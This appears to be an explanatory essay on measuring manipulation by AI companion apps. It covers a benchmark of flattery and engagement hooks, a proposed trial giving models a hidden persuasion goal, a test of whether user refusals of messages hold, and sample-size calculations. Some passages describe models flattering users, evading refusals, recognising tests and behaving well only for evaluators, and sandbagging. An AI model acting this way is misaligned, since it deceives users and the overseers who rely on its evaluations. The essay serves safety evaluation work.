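The researchers took or adapted 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations. They had 26 models answer each one, and another model judged each answer against the rules that the message was likely to test, for a total of 3,147 checks per model. Grok-4.7 broke rules in the fewest checks (13.8%), followed by GPT-6-Astra (19.2%). Claude Opus 5.5 broke rules in 28.6%, although it scores higher than Grok-4.7 on general ability. These percentages combine nine rules, so they do not show how often models used engagement hooks.

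The code also tells developers not to introduce surprise messages or push notifications unless an informed adult has asked for them, and not to rely on excessive notifications to drive return visits. The benchmark leaves these rules out because nobody can check them from a single reply. The researchers did look for replies that suggested a new channel of communication without being asked, but they found none in the ChatGPT data and dropped that rule too. The absence of such replies is unsurprising, since the data came from a chatbot that people had opened themselves.

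A second test on 229 longer conversations suggests that first replies only imperfectly predict later ones, even in the same chat. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations, largely because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there. None of these conversations had more than five turns, so a companion's fortieth message could differ even more from its first.

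Testing a model's text can help compare models, detect when a new release has become more flattering, and show that a certain kind of message is possible, but it can't measure how the messages affect people. In Akbulut's studies, 30.3% of the model's replies on public policy contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they only gave it a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it mostly on people who were already resisting. But a developer who judged how dangerous models are by counting their guilt-inducing lines could easily rank them in the wrong order.

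Huang and colleagues describe the behaviours as precursors of harm, without claiming that a single bad reply harms a user. They write that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

### An eight-week trial

A trial that randomly switches a companion's outbound messages on or off, and then follows what people believe and do, could work like this:

1. Recruit adults who use an AI companion or want to try one. Tell them that the study is about influence, that the AI may argue for things, and that it may or may not write to them first.
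2. Give everyone the same app, model and memory. Randomly decide whether each person's app can send messages, and separately whether the model has a hidden goal, such as getting the person to buy an invented supplement. This makes four groups.
3. Run the timer for everyone. In the groups without messages, have code discard each draft and keep a copy for the researchers. The model's memory must not record these drafts as sent.
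4. Pay people for answering questionnaires, never for opening the app. Send the questionnaires by a separate route, so that they don't double as reminders.
5. For eight weeks, record how often people return after a day or more away. Measure their beliefs on a 100-point scale, and give them chances to act with real money. For dependence, use a questionnaire and also ask how much they would want to be paid to give up the app for a week.
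6. Then stop the messages, leave the app available, and repeat the measurements 12 and 20 weeks after the start.

To test the claim that a model cannot manipulate people, researchers would give a hidden goal to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and let it choose when to message people. They would randomly assign some people to get no messages, because effects that build up over eight weeks can only be measured against such a group. A micro-randomised trial has no such group because it randomises moments rather than people.

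With invented numbers, the average change in belief after eight weeks might look like this:

| | Replies only | Can also write first |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden goal | 1 point | 2 points |
| Hidden goal | 4 points | 9 points |

The hidden goal adds 3 points when the model can only reply (4 − 1) and 7 when it can also write first (9 − 2). Being able to write first therefore gives a model that is trying to persuade 4 extra points of influence (7 − 3). A trial with only the left-hand column, which is roughly what developers run now, would miss those 4 points.

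The trial's length depends on how quickly persuasion fades. If effects halve every 14 days, an eight-week trial captures about 94% of the level they would eventually reach, and if they halve every 22 days, about 83%. The follow-up can distinguish between two reasons people return to the app. If people in the messaging groups open the app no more often than everyone else once the messages stop, the messages were bringing them back each time. If they still open it more often, they have probably formed a habit.

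The analysis has to count everyone in the group they started in, even people who mute the app in the first week. Otherwise the messaging groups would gradually shrink to people who like the messages. This would make the messages look better at bringing people back than they are, and could hide harm to people who left.

### Do refusals hold?

A separate test should check whether the system stops messaging people when they ask it to. Most of this test needs no human participants, because it measures whether the software sends anything. Evaluators can set up scripted accounts, end each conversation with some kind of refusal, and move the system's clock forward.

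The refusals should vary as much as real ones do. Some would be explicit, such as "please don't write until Monday", and others vague, such as "I might go quiet for a bit". Some test users would politely decline one message, ignore three in a row, or switch off push notifications but leave email on. Phrases from real conversations would be better than ones that evaluators invent, and Huang's team have shown how to find and adapt such messages. The system fails if it sends a message through any channel before the period ends. It also fails if the model uses the goodbye to get around the refusal, for example by talking the user into a daily reminder.

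Evaluators could run this test thousands of times. If the app from the earlier example checks 240 times before the week ends, 4,603 scripted accounts would need about 1.1 million model runs. That is a lot, but it puts no one at risk. Evaluators should test the complete product, including its send gate, because testing the model alone would miss faults in the code.

The model might detect that a user is scripted. Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest several checks for a model that underperforms on purpose, including adding random noise to its parameters. Noise should make an honest model gradually worse, so if performance improves at first, the noise may have disrupted an attempt to hide an ability. In the refusal test, the concern is that the model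 behaves well only for the evaluators, so evaluators should also compare the scripted accounts with what happened when real participants in the eight-week trial asked to be left alone.

### How many people?

The exact number of trials behind the earlier figure of about 4,600, for a success rate below 0.1% at 99% confidence, is the smallest n that satisfies

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

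To make this claim, evaluators need 4,603 trials in which no one is manipulated. If one person is manipulated, they need about 6,600 trials in total, and if two are, about 8,400.

In a test of single conversations, 4,603 trials could take a few thousand hours. In the eight-week trial, each person counts only once, because conversations with the same person affect one another. The group with both messages and a hidden goal therefore needs 4,603 people, or about 706 years of use in total. They can all take part at the same time, but many will drop out. If about 31% finished, as in *Talk2AI*, the researchers would have to recruit about 15,000 people for that group alone.

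The results would also arrive late, because the last follow-up comes 20 weeks, or nearly five months, after the start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a trial that began at the first release would have finished around the time of the second.

A worse problem is that some people would do the harmful thing anyway. Suppose the trial counts people who stop taking a prescribed medicine, and 1% would stop without any influence from the AI. That is about 46 of 4,603 participants, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart from people the model had manipulated into stopping. They would have to compare groups with and without the AI's influence, which takes far more people.

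| What the trial should show | Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model manipulates fewer than 0.1% of people | Nobody would do the harmful thing without the model, and nobody in the trial does it | 4,603 in one group |
| The model raises the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points | 1% would do it anyway, and the model has no effect | About 199,000 in each of two groups |
| The right to send messages adds 3 points to the average effect of a hidden goal | Changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points | About 8,700 across four groups |

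The trials in the second and third rows each have an 80% chance of reaching their result. The second row uses 99% confidence, and the third uses the usual 5% significance level. A well-funded research group could run the trial in the third row, which would show whether outbound messages matter on average but could not show that they are harmless to nearly everyone.

Testing with an invented supplement removes the background rate of purchases, because people can't buy a product they have never heard of. But the developer would probably still see some successes. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation changed what people gave. Good reasons presumably persuaded some of those donors, so researchers would have to read the transcripts to separate persuasion from manipulation. A more harmful request would succeed less often, but no ethics board should allow a test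 that could seriously hurt people.

### Who could take part

Akbulut's team write that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they used invented supplements and small sums. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception, read about it and had to pass a quiz. That is probably enough after one conversation about a supplement, but it may not be for someone who has confided in a companion for two months and then learns that it had a hidden goal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder as they were about to lose access, so even ending the study could hurt. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early, and a person, not the app, should check on participants each week.

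Researchers would also have to exclude children and people in crisis, who are among the people the lawsuits are about. Suppose one user in 200 is highly susceptible, screening keeps all of them out, and nobody else can be manipulated. A trial with 4,603 participants would then find no cases of manipulation, and the developer would report a rate below 0.1%. The true rate among users would be 0.5%, and a larger trial would not reveal it. The developer could limit the claim to people like the participants, but then the product would have to keep everyone else out, and age checks that rely on a typed date of birth don't do that.

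Researchers could also randomly switch the messages off for some people who already get them. Nobody would get more contact than they otherwise would have, so including vulnerable users is easier to justify. This still carries some risk, because someone who relies on a nightly check-in might miss it badly. It also leaves out everyone who has already quit the app because of its messages.

Researchers could try to get around these limits with simulated users, played by a second model, which can go through thousands of eight-week histories without any harm, but the results may not apply to real people. Akbulut's team found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two converse differently. Whether someone comes back is even harder to simulate. A real person's reply on Wednesday evening depends on where the phone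 is and how the day went, while a simulated user returns because a model has written that it does.

Simulations are still useful for preparing the human trial. Evaluators could have the model try many strategies on simulated users, see which product settings produce the worst messages, and then test those settings on people. This would also give more reason to believe that the trial tested the model's full ability to manipulate.

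### The experiments companies already run

The second row of the table, with nearly 400,000 people in all, is beyond almost any university. But Mercari's test of email titles had over a million users, and companies such as Duolingo routinely randomise their notifications. An app of that size could get much closer to an answer by changing experiments that it already runs:

- Keep a random group that gets no outbound messages for at least eight weeks. Many tests compare only one message with another.
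- Ask a random sample in both groups about loneliness, dependence and whether they want the messages, and follow up with people who don't answer.
- Report results separately for the heaviest users.
- Record refusals, mutes and deletions as outcomes in their own right, alongside clicks and daily users.

If the messages bring people back but those people say they would rather not have been contacted, the company has found a problem that its usual measures would have counted as a success.

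Such an experiment tests the product as it is, with a model that has no hidden goal and may be behaving well. If the messages manipulate people, the claim that the model can't do so is false. A harmless result doesn't prove the claim, because the model may have an ability to manipulate people that it didn't use during the experiment.
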